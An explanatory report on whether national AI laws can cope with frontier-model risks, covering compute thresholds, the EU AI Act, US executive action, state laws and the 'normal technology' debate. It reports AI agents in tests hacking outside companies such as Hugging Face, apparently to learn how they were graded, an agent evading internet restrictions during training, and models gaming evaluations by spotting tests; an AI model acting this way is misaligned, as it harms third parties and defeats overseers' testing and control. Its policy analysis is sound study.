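# Whether national AI regulation can cope with the risks of highly capable AI systems

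## What national AI laws exist and what they would have to cope with

National AI regulation consists of the statutes, executive orders, agency rules and official guidance that shape how companies build and use artificial intelligence. Most of it deals with everyday uses such as hiring software, chatbots and faked images. A smaller and newer part deals with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and with frontier developers, the few companies that train them. A single frontier model can write software, answer questions about chemistry and operate other programs, so its uses are hard to foresee when the developer trains it. The European Union counts as a national regulator here because its AI Act binds companies directly in every member state.

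The number of AI laws a country has is a poor guide to how well it deals with frontier models. American state lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150 of them, according to *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for legislators (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026). The primer sorts the harms behind these bills into six groups: disinformation, bias in automated decisions, loss of privacy, economic harm, security threats and psychological harm. The gravest dangers from frontier models fall mostly within security threats, so a legislature can pass many deepfake laws without addressing them.

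### Three classes of severe risk

The severe risks are deliberate misuse, a model acting outside the scope its operators authorised, and large-scale accident. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review guided by more than 100 experts, instead groups loss of control and unreliability together as "malfunctions" and adds a category of systemic risks, such as effects on jobs. For legal purposes it helps to separate the two malfunctions, because a model that breaks into a computer nobody told it to touch raises different questions of fault from a model that botches an assigned job.

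Misuse means using a model to do harm on purpose, above all to attack computer systems or to make biological or chemical weapons. Criminals and state-associated groups already use AI tools in their cyber operations, according to AI companies' own security analyses cited by Bengio and colleagues. The evidence on weapons is more indirect. Several developers released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help, but this does not show that anyone has received such help. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) recounts that the US government intervened in June 2026 over concerns that users could bypass the safety features of two new models from the developer Anthropic.

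A model acts outside its authorised scope when it takes steps that neither its developer nor its user asked for or permitted. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models under test had broken into outside organisations' systems. By December, the Associated Press was treating unauthorised cyberattacks by frontier models as established fact in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Criminal law fits such cases badly because it depends on identifying a person who chose the target.

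An ordinary error is enough to cause an accident, even without a malicious user or a model that oversteps, if many people or machines depend on the same model or if the model can act before anyone checks it. Both conditions hold. Bengio and colleagues count at least 700 million weekly users of leading AI systems, and those systems still struggle to recover from basic errors in longer pieces of work. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, add that a model with access to tools can complete several steps and change an outside system before a person reviews the result. However, no frontier-model accident on the scale of a major industrial disaster appears to be on record, so concern about accidents rests on these conditions rather than on past events.

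### Four tasks, and no agreed pass mark

To cope with the risks of highly capable AI systems, a country's law has to do four things. It has to prevent harm by getting developers to take precautions before a model can hurt anyone. It has to detect danger, so that the authorities learn what a model can do or has already done. It has to stop a dangerous model, which takes both the legal power and the practical means to halt its training, use or sale. If these fail, it has to compensate the victims.

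Each task has its own legal tools. For prevention, several laws require developers to write a safety framework, which sets out the severe risks they test for and what they will do at each level of risk. Detection relies on incident reports, which are notices to a public authority that a model has caused or nearly caused serious harm, and on independent audits, in which an outside body checks the developer's safety claims. The remaining tools might resemble those in bills before the US Congress. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a developer's work on a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", the AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut their systems down, and the CLAIM Act would let victims of AI hacking sue.

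A law can do well at one task and badly at another, and the tasks also depend on each other. An official with the power to halt models cannot use it if nobody tells her that a model is dangerous. Bengio and colleagues found that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release.

There is no agreed measure of how well a law must perform these tasks to be adequate. Bank supervisors have one for part of their job. International rules fix how much capital a bank must hold against its loans, and an auditor can check the figure. No AI regulator works to a comparable number, such as a tolerable yearly probability of catastrophe or a maximum number of hours to halt a model. Prabhakar and colleagues have made a careful attempt to compare national policies, citing the provision that supports each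 score. They state that they score what a government provides on paper and do not estimate whether enforcement succeeds.

Some of this vagueness will be hard to remove. When a law is meant to prevent harm, a year without incidents may be due to the law or to luck. Bengio and colleagues also describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, while governments that wait for conclusive data leave people exposed. People who agree on every fact about a law can still disagree about whether it is enough, because they tolerate different amounts of remaining risk.

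### The choices a legislature makes

A legislature can set rules that apply before harm occurs, or it can rely on liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, which courts enforce afterwards. Liability is attractive in a fast-moving field because no official needs to know which precautions are right, and the company that will have to pay has reason to find out. It is less so when victims cannot prove what caused their loss, or when the loss exceeds everything the company owns. Rules that apply before harm avoid those problems but require the regulator to know in advance what a safe developer does. Curl and Rozenshtein also ask which party could prevent a given harm at the lowest cost, the "least-cost avoider", and that party differs from one harm to another.

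Lawmakers must also decide whom to regulate. Sector-specific rules govern one field of activity, such as medicines or banking, through that field's regulator, whatever technology a company uses. A dedicated frontier law places duties on frontier developers, regardless of how people later use their models. Curl and Rozenshtein divide the supply chain into seven stages, from chip makers through cloud providers and model developers to end users, and observe that interventions nearer the start of the chain are blunter. A duty on the developer, for example, affects every later use of the model, including harmless ones. A duty on hospitals is far more precise, but it does not cover a hacker with no connection to a hospital. The EU chose both approaches, with one set of duties for high-risk uses and another for general-purpose models.

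Finally, rules may be binding or voluntary. Bengio and colleagues report that twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and that most such risk management was still voluntary at the start of 2026. Voluntary rules are quick to write and can go into more technical detail than a statute, but Prabhakar and colleagues note that a company faces no penalty for ignoring them. The distinction between binding and voluntary rules is not always clear. In the EU, a developer may use a voluntary code of practice to show that it complies with binding duties, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A statute can also impose a duty but leave the way it operates to rules that officials have yet to write.

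### Compute thresholds

Most laws aimed at frontier developers identify them by a compute threshold, which applies the law to a model once its training has taken more than a given number of arithmetic operations. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model is presumed to have systemic risk, the EU's legal category for the most capable models, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer may contest this presumption, and the Commission may also designate a model below the threshold. American laws and bills generally set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26.

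For today's language models engineers estimate the figure as

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU's line. Twice the text would put it well over.

Lawmakers like to use training compute as the measure for practical reasons. Developers have to reserve chips before training begins, so they know the figure in advance and the law can apply before the model exists. Outsiders can roughly check the figure. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. The threshold also exempts universities and small companies, which makes a bill easier to pass.

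But compute is a proxy for danger, and it is becoming a less accurate one. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from post-training, the techniques developers apply after the initial training, and from letting a model use more computing power when it answers. Prabhakar and colleagues put the initial training of V3, a December 2024 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, at 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 10^10 chip-seconds. At a plausible 300 to 400 trillion operations a second per chip, that is 3 or 4 × 10^24 operations, well below even the EU's threshold. A month later DeepSeek released R1, which showed how much reasoning ability post-training could produce.

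An alternative is to measure dangerous capability directly. The US government has begun to do so under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Agencies are to build a classified benchmark of advanced cyber capabilities, and the Director of the National Security Agency decides which models meet the threshold for "covered frontier models". This is closer to what the government cares about, but developers may have little idea where the threshold lies, as the lawyers whom Slaughter and May interviewed pointed out. A cyber benchmark will also not identify models that are dangerous because of their biological capabilities.

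### The main instruments in December 2026

| Jurisdiction | Main instrument | Does it bind frontier developers? | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act | Yes, with extra duties for models with systemic risk (presumed above 10^25 operations) | European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| US federal government | Executive Order 14409 (June 2026); White House accord (September 2026) | No, both are voluntary | Nobody | None |
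| US states | California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (in force since January 2026); New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Yes, above 10^26 operations | State attorneys general | California: $1 million per violation. New York: $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| United Kingdom | No AI statute; existing sector regulators and voluntary testing | Not as such | Each regulator in its own field | None specific to frontier models |
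| China | Interim Measures for generative AI services (2023) | Yes, if they offer a service to the public | Cyberspace Administration of China, with other ministries | Suspension of the service, plus fines under other statutes |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act (in force since January 2026) | Yes, above 10^26 operations | Ministry of Science and ICT | 30 million won (roughly $20,000) |
| Japan | AI Promotion Act (2025) | No enforceable duties | Cabinet, through guidance | None |

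Some rows are more reliable than others. The EU's fine comes from the official text as it stood on 27 July 2026. The British and Japanese rows draw on Prabhakar and colleagues' survey, which covers the period up to 15 August 2026. The rows for the American states, China and South Korea give the rules as those governments issued them and leave out any later amendments.

The penalties differ by several orders of magnitude. For a developer with $20 billion in annual turnover, the EU's maximum fine is $600 million, compared with $1 million for a violation in California and about $20,000 in South Korea. Under *Article 101*, the European Commission can fine a developer for breaching the model duties themselves, supplying misleading information, or refusing access to a model that officials want to evaluate. The last two grounds matter for detecting breaches, because without them a regulator sees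 only what the company chooses to show.

At the US federal level, the executive order allows developers to choose whether to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft had 90 days, according to Slaughter and May's interviewees, and the administration shortened the period after industry objected. The order expressly does not authorise any mandatory licence or clearance for new models. Agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework, but on 9 September a group of advocacy organisations was still asking the President to publish it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Later that month, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord created no new regulatory requirements, according to Mascellino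 (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

The government used its export-control powers to direct Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two of the most capable models in the world. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so on 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, it cut off everyone. By 26 June more than 100 approved American organisations had Mythos 5 back, and on 30 June the government lifted the restrictions, except those on Mythos 5 for organisations outside the United States. The warning that prompted the directive reportedly came from Amazon, by way of the Treasury Secretary, who does not oversee AI testing. So the United States can stop a model without an AI statute, at least when the developer cooperates, but it lacked an orderly way of learning that a model might need to be stopped.

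Congress may yet pass a binding federal AI law. The nearest candidate is the FRONTIER Act, which would cover only developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The bill's original text would have barred states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports. Displacing state law with federal law in this way is called preemption. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that Representative Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the bill, is rewriting it as a "floor", under which stricter state laws would survive, and that her Republican co-author has not yet agreed. In early December the Associated Press found no consensus in Congress on preemption or on what a final law should contain.

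Unlike the EU, Britain has left AI to its existing regulators. Its AI Security Institute, a government body, tests frontier models, but developers participate voluntarily.

China probably has the most demanding pre-release requirements of any country in the table, but they are chiefly about content, such as material that threatens state power or social stability, rather than the dangers of highly capable AI. Under the Interim Measures, a company whose service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. The Measures exempt organisations that develop a model without offering it to the public, so they do not cover internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside the company. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, addresses AI ethics and risk monitoring only in general terms, and the official framework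 that discusses loss of control over AI is voluntary. This gap is significant because, according to Prabhakar and colleagues, independent assessments in mid-2026 placed the leading Chinese systems only three to eight months behind the strongest closed American ones.

On paper, South Korea's AI Basic Act resembles a smaller version of the EU's AI Act. The developer of a system above the compute threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and must monitor and respond to safety incidents. The Ministry of Science and ICT can investigate a company and order it to stop or correct a violation. A company can be fined for defying such an order, failing to appoint a local representative or failing to tell users that they are dealing with AI, but not directly for breaching the safety duties. The ministry also promised not to fine anyone for at least a year, which covers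 all of 2026.

Japan's AI Promotion Act has no sanctions. Prabhakar and colleagues describe it as working through guidance, requests for information and public disclosure. It presumably relies on Japanese companies not wanting the government to name them in public. It is harder to say whether a foreign frontier developer would care as much.

All the fines in the table go to public treasuries, not to people harmed by a model. A hospital that loses its records to an AI agent, or a family that loses someone in an accident, has to sue under ordinary negligence, product liability or contract law, which is far older than any of these instruments.

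## The view that existing law and regulators are enough

Ordinary civil and criminal law already applies to harm done with AI. Some scholars, think tanks, trade associations and officials conclude that governments should enforce existing law, extend it where it proves weak, and mostly leave model development alone. The fullest defence of this view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to earlier general-purpose technologies, which took decades to transform society and which people learned to control by fairly ordinary means.

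### The argument step by step

Put together from its holders' writings, the case runs as follows.

1. Fraud, hacking and negligence are unlawful whatever tool the wrongdoer uses. When the internet brought new kinds of injury, courts adapted tort law, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence. According to the legal scholar Anat Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, the tort system changed but "was not replaced or reinvented", and she sees no reason why judges and juries could not do the same for AI.

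2. Harm happens in particular uses, and expert regulators already supervise most of the dangerous ones. Aviation regulators, for example, hold AI to the industry's existing safety standards. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think that "regulators' emphasis on AI use over development is appropriate", apart from a few exceptions such as transparency requirements.

3. A model often lacks the information that separates a harmful request from a harmless one. Someone planning to break into a company might ask a model to summarise employees' public profiles and then to write each of them a friendly email. A marketing department asks for the same things. What turns these tasks into an attack is the way the attacker's own software combines them. Building a model that nobody can misuse is, in Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison, like "trying to make a computer that cannot be used for bad things".

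4. Rules on models rest on forecasts that nobody can check. An insurer can price car accidents from past accidents, and a poker player can work out the odds from the deck. AI catastrophe has no comparable record and no precise theory, so the published probabilities are personal judgements, which often differ by orders of magnitude. A liberal state, on this view, should not restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

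5. Rules written today will harden around today's technology and favour large firms. A law that labels all of insurance "high-risk" puts a program that decides claims in the same class as one that reads scanned forms. Licences for powerful models would leave fewer companies making them, and a weakness in a model that everyone relies on is a weakness everywhere.

6. Defences close to the potential victim work against every model, including those that no regulator has seen. An email filter can stop a phishing message regardless of who or what wrote it. A company that sells synthetic DNA can screen its orders for dangerous sequences. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, are only months behind the best closed ones, so a law that keeps a capability from criminals will not keep it from them for long.

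Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting policy "resilience", by which they mean preparing society to absorb shocks from any source and limit the damage.

The complaint about rigid categories applies well to the EU's list of high-risk uses, but much less to frontier laws with a compute threshold, which exclude small firms. The point about missing context is persuasive for phishing, but not for cases where a model attacks an outside company during its developer's own tests, because the developer then knows what it asked the model to do.

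The objection to forecasts also applies to claims that a risk is small, since those require an estimate too. Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept this. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system causes disaster by acting against its developer's or user's intent, a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the matter. In the meantime, they favour policies that would help whether or not the risk proves real, including transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, reporting of harmful events and protection for whistleblowers. The new frontier laws contain similar measures, and Narayanan and Kapoor object mainly to rules on what companies may build or release.

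### Who holds the view

People may think existing law is enough because they do not believe AI poses severe risks. Lind (2026), for instance, likens the fear of extinction to the panic over Covid in *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic*. But someone who dismisses extinction could still expect severe harm, such as a long power grid failure that nearly everyone would survive. Dan Lahav, whose company Irregular tests frontier models for their developers, puts the chance of human extinction by the end of the decade "very close to zero" in Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames 'Error'* (2026). Yet OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google have all disclosed hacking incidents in tests that Irregular oversaw.

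Narayanan and Kapoor are among those who accept severe risk but distrust new restrictions. In Persuasion's interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan included existential threats among the "valid things to worry about". In May 2026 he and Kapoor published *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had suggested that AI's dangers could justify stopping companies from selling some products. They agree with Thompson that criminals will misuse AI, but worry that a government that holds back one model to keep dangerous capabilities out of circulation will then have to license releases, restrict open-weight models, and perhaps control what researchers publish.

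They support this with the history of encryption. The US government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed back doors that would let officials read private messages, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released such software. Courts and later administrations undid most of this, and encryption later made online banking possible. This history is a fair warning about official overreach, but it cannot show that every powerful technology will turn out as well.

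The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, puts more weight on the innovation that regulation might prevent. Adam Thierer, one of its fellows, proposed in 2024 that legislators observe a "learning period" before writing new AI rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, has argued for a single national rulebook. It mainly objects to fifty sets of state rules, so it could accept a federal AI law that R Street would oppose.

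The Trump administration argues for deregulation. Companies must be "unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape", according to the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, said at an international AI summit in India in February 2026 that he favoured regulation sector by sector, as MeriTalk reported. He also rejected global governance of AI, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Even the voluntary testing order of June 2026 was contentious inside the administration. Less than two weeks earlier, Trump had postponed a signing ceremony because he feared that a similar policy would weaken America's technological lead, Newsday (2026) noted.

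In practice the administration has been less restrained. Narayanan and Kapoor describe three marks of an "extraordinary" intervention: the government acts on harm it expects rather than harm it has seen, restricts people who are not responsible for the harm, and relies on unilateral executive power. The June export-control directive to Anthropic arguably had all three, so relying on existing law does not guarantee restraint. An old power that Congress granted for another purpose can be blunter than a new statute with defined thresholds and a right of appeal.

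People can also support this policy without thinking that AI is normal. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, calls Narayanan and Kapoor's picture of AI "deeply wrong" but says their policy conclusions may be correct. It argues that if AI is exceptionally powerful, a country cannot safely slow its own defences while its adversaries improve their attacks.

### What changed in the summer of 2026

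In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, hundreds of OpenAI's agents reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find out how the evaluation graded them. Similar incidents soon came to light, and in September Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) revised their position in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They admit that they had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while a company develops and tests a model. They also admit that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how fast AI could improve in a single field such as hacking while remaining mediocre in others.

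The failures in these tests seem to have had mundane causes. Lahav told Bloomberg that his company had not isolated some tests as intended, and that it fixed the fault the same day. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, also blames faulty test environments and thinks that years-old cybersecurity standards would have prevented the failures. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that known methods would have stopped the Hugging Face attack, but they do not expect those methods to contain more capable agents without further research.

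A mundane explanation of these incidents partly supports and partly weakens the view that existing law is enough. Courts have centuries of experience with companies that fail to take ordinary care, which is what seems to have happened here. But the standards were old and well known, and the companies still did not make sure that the tests followed them, even though they were rich and had strong reasons to avoid a scandal. Thallam suggests that Congress could require incident reports. Kapoor and Narayanan now want policymakers to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do, and to set standards for how these companies organise their safety work. These proposals are modest, but they go beyond current law, and they show that the best-known defenders of the view no longer hold its simplest version.

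They still reject the assumption that an agent out of its operators' control is bound to cause a catastrophe, and they would rather spend money on defenses against specific dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. They also think the incidents support what they call the continuity hypothesis. The agents misbehaved in public view while they were still far from able to do serious harm and were poor at covering their tracks, and the public reacted strongly. If that pattern lasts, society will get warnings that it can act on. It may not last, because better models could learn to cover their tracks.

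### How well the downstream defences are holding

The defences this argument relies on came under strain in 2026. Microsoft's November security update fixed 1,235 vulnerabilities, up from 63 a year earlier, according to Observer's *Why Major Technology Systems Keep Experiencing Outages, and What Leaders Should Do* (2026). VulnCheck, a security research firm, counted more than 100,000 published vulnerabilities during the year, over twice the total for 2025, and one of its researchers attributes most of the increase to AI.

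In one respect these figures support Narayanan and Kapoor, who predicted that AI would help defenders find their own weaknesses. But somebody has to assess and fix each flaw and test the repair, and technology departments have not grown to keep up with this work. Installing a repair without testing it can break the system, but delaying it is also risky because attackers may start using a known flaw within days.

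It is unclear whether this strain has already caused serious failures. In November 2026 Microsoft, the US air traffic control network, several banks and the National Security Agency all suffered outages. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed the agency's outage on a software patch. In *We Get the Infrastructure We Pay For*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) thinks the outages were unrelated and, as far as anyone knows, not caused by cyberattacks or AI. His explanation is that much of the infrastructure is old, hobbyists maintain a surprising amount of it without pay, and society increasingly depends on the same few systems.

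The law does little to make these systems robust. Help Net Security's *The checklist problem behind critical infrastructure cyber safety* (2026) describes a study by researchers at George Mason University of 292 American policy documents on critical infrastructure from 2000 to 2025. For computer systems that control physical equipment, the researchers found only eight duties concerning recovery from a failure, and seven of those just required the operator to notify the government.

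Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this problem. They expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies to be at real risk, and they want governments to fund AI-assisted testing of such systems and rewards for people who report flaws. These measures need legislation, money and cooperation between agencies, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede that "we are not great at normal policymaking". People who rely on downstream defences are therefore arguing that government should put new effort into protecting potential targets, which is a different claim from saying that existing law is enough. The US government has not yet made that effort on the scale required.

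### Voluntary restraint

Defenders of the view can reply that companies will address much of what the law does not cover, because unsafe products are bad for business. Narayanan and Kapoor give self-driving cars as an example. Waymo was cautious and came to lead the market. Uber had a lax safety culture and had to sell its self-driving unit, and Cruise, which had deployed its cars aggressively, was about to shut down when they wrote. But they say Cruise fell behind in large part because it lost its licence, which weakens the example, since frontier AI developers do not need a licence that a regulator could revoke. It can also be harder to trace harm to an AI model than to identify the car that hit a pedestrian.

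The main American agreement on voluntary restraint is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. Trump signed it with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* (2026).

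The accord fills one page and asks each company to take four steps:

1. Monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended behaviour, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and ensure that they do not hack other systems.
2. Give an internal team the authority to check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. Have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the same controls.
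4. Appoint an independent committee of the board to oversee the controls and receive the internal and external reports.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* (2026) notes that the accord creates no common auditor and prescribes no testing method, so two companies could both comply while checking very different things. Using an outside evaluator is no guarantee either, since the July and earlier incidents included tests run by one, Irregular. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the text allows that its measures may later become law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the current terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves".

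Companies have also paused or delayed work without any agreement to do so, which is better evidence for the view than the accord. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release, and delayed its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September an OpenAI agent got around a restriction on internet access during training, and the company halted further training and tool use for its most capable models. It then shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal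 tests, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal.

These decisions were costly in a competitive market, and no AI statute required them. But they came after something had gone wrong, and the company alone decided how long each pause should last. They do not show whether a developer would stop for a year while a rival overtook it.

Anthropic has said that it might not pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to promise such a pause, but the version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that promise. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer hold back if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

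Anthropic's main reason was that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe, because the least careful companies would then set the pace and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. The company added that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that no developer could meet the strictest security requirements alone.

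These reasons are serious, and a company that believed them would be acting responsibly by its own standards. But they also count against relying on voluntary promises, because they describe a developer that might want to stop but thinks it can't unless others do too. A binding rule for all American developers would remove part of that difficulty, though not the part that comes from foreign rivals. Anthropic did pause some of its work six months later without the old promise, but nobody outside the company could have made it do so.

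### What has to be true for existing law to be enough

Apart from people who deny severe risk altogether, anyone who holds this view has to believe most of the following:

- Courts can trace a very large loss to the company responsible, and that company can pay for it.
- Some regulator with the power to act supervises most of the activities through which severe harm would come. Criminals' own computers and developers' internal tests are the obvious places to look for exceptions.
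- Developers will take sensible precautions before release even if no statute tells them to.
- Dangerous behaviour will show itself first in incidents small enough to learn from.
- Hospitals, utilities and public agencies can repair their weaknesses before attackers with similar models exploit them, and governments will pay where the operators cannot.
- Companies will keep their safety promises when doing so means falling behind a competitor.

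## The view that countries need a dedicated law for frontier developers

Supporters of a dedicated frontier law mostly accept that courts and sector regulators can deal with everyday harm from AI. They worry about the period before a model has any everyday uses. A developer cannot fully predict which abilities a model will acquire during training. For weeks or months afterwards, only the developer's staff can find out whether it can write working attack software or guide someone through a difficult step in making a pathogen. No sector regulator is responsible for asking them what they found. A medicines agency examines a diagnostic program because doctors will use it on patients, but a newly trained general-purpose model could be used in any sector.

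They conclude that the law should place duties on the developer at that early stage, beginning with a safety framework and incident reports.

The incidents of 2026 support much of this argument. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so rules for the companies that deploy AI products would not have helped. But Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models before release when developers allow it, so the argument goes too far in claiming that only the developer can see the danger. It would be more accurate to say that outsiders need the developer's permission to examine a model that early, unless a law gives them access.

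### From licences to "trust but verify"

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues gave the argument its standard form in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They described three problems: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, users find ways around a released model's safeguards, and abilities spread quickly once somebody publishes, copies or steals a model. They proposed safety standards, registration and reporting requirements to show regulators what companies were doing, and ways to make companies comply, possibly including licences. They also acknowledged that these rules could slow innovation or fall under the influence of the companies they were meant to control.

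California's legislature first passed a strict bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm and let the attorney general sue those that did not. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, citing various flaws (Farella Braun + Martel, *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*). Partly because of the controversy over SB 1047, state legislators began to write bills that focused more on transparency and less on liability, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a foreign-policy think tank.

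After the veto, a group of academics wrote the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, published in June 2025 with the motto "trust but verify". Under this approach, the law relies on developers to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, because they know most about their own models. Public bodies then check their claims. In September 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, a law based on this approach.

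*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, gives the fullest account of the approach. It presents SB 53 as a response to the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting too early and acting too late. A legislature that does not know which precautions work can still require companies to reveal what they are doing and what happens. It is unlikely to regret having that information, whatever researchers later find.

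This is a sensible way to act under uncertainty, but it only eases the dilemma. If the first clear evidence of a danger is a catastrophe, an incident report will come too late. Somebody also has to act on the information. Ziosi and colleagues accept that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". They want California to build its capacity to evaluate models, ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The field is small enough that one of these researchers now works for the California office that receives incident reports, and another works for Anthropic.

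Some people who would oppose licences support disclosure. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, compares the three state laws in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) and calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies finds signs of an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, even though the federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI.

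### California, New York and Illinois

SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, have heavier duties.

The law addresses catastrophic risk, defined as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition does not require the model to have a mind, though The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* somewhat mocks the idea of a model escaping control as "semi-sentient"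 AI.

A large developer has to write a safety framework, publish it and follow it. According to Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025), the framework must cover, among other things:

- how the company reviews its risk assessments and precautions before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
- how it uses outside parties to assess catastrophic risks;
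- how it protects unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft;
- how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents.

The law requires the company to explain the tests and thresholds it has chosen, but does not name a test that every model must take or a score that would bar a release. If the company makes a material change to its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change.

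Each time a frontier developer releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report on the model's intended uses and restrictions. In that report, large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and what outside evaluators did. They must also send the California Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

Developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. The law defines these incidents narrowly. A loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around its controls can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A break-in at another company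 that injures nobody might therefore not be reportable, even though the law is meant to collect this kind of evidence.

A company can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish required information, makes a false statement about its catastrophic risks, fails to report an incident or violates its own framework. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic risks.

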